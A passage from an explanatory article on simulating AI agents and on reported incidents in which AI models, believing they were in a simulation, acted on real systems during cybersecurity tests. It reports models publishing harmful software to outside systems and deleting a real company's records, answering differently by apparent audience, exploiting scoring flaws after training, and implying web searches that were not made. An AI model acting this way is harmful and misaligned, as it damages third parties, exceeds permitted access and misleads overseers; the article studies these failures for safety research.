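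These improvements gave the simulator four sources of information:

- the record of the original task
- a copy of the code as it was at the time
- a database of earlier commands and responses
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

The result is striking, but a different judge might notice differences that this one missed. Also, the simulation was meant to forecast how a new model would behave, and nobody used it to train a model to be cautious.

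Simulating accidents may be harder than simulating ordinary work. Williams and colleagues note that the original record helps less when the new model takes a very different path, as happens when an agent makes an unusual mistake. The simulator can determine the effects of deleting a file by running the command on its copy of the code, but it has no copy of a bank or of the person who receives a mistaken payment.

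Small differences between simulated and real environments can also hide a problem. In a separate forecast for ChatGPT, the researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse its web browser as a calculator, while behaving as if it had searched the web, in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of this error to such differences.

### When models said the real world was a simulation

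In 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, disclosed four incidents in which its models acted on real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. One model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, and another deleted records belonging to a real company.

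Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) covered the first three incidents and described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. According to the report, the models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation.

In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic revised this diagnosis, concluding that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they had said. Two of the four models had described the real internet as a simulation, and the other two had mostly assumed that the systems they reached were part of the exercise.

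Anthropic tested these stated beliefs most thoroughly in Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the harmful software. When separate copies of the model saw each response from the outside systems in isolation, they judged 79% of the responses to be from real systems. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear description of the responses as coming from real systems. This comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat, because the copies hadn't seen the earlier context, which gave the original model some reason to expect a simulation.

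In a second experiment, Anthropic replayed the moment before the model committed to publishing the software and added stronger evidence that the system was real. The model said that its target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11% without the added evidence. But it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. If its belief in a simulation had been the main reason it went ahead, weakening that belief should have made it stop more often. It did abandon the original plan when told outright in a message that the system was on the public internet, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

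Its answers also depended on their apparent audience. It acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note. Developers therefore can't rely on asking an agent whether it has learned caution.

These incidents show that a model may treat the idea that it is in a simulation as permission to cause harm, which could undermine practice with simulated hazards. They don't show that such practice fails, because the models were being tested on their ability to attack computer systems, not practicing how to avoid accidents. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models. In every harmful run, the model had said that at least part of the situation was fake. Since it was right, these rates may not predict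 what it would do in a real system.

Badly designed practice can also teach harmful habits. Anthropic trained a version of one model on simulated tasks that encouraged it to exploit flaws in the scoring. In a simplified simulation of another company's security incident, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight released models did. Better practice seems to help. Adding training tasks designed to improve a model's alignment reduced biased reasoning on a test that Anthropic had kept separate, although that test was also a simulation.

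The lesson of checking whether an action is allowed may carry over better, because the answer doesn't depend on recognizing a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7, the model that deleted the records, had recognized that the company was real. In replays, it acted on the company's system 69% of the time, and more evidence that the company was real hardly changed this. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and a direct prohibition in its instructions reduced it to zero. But the model questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays, which matters because real hazards often come without a notice.
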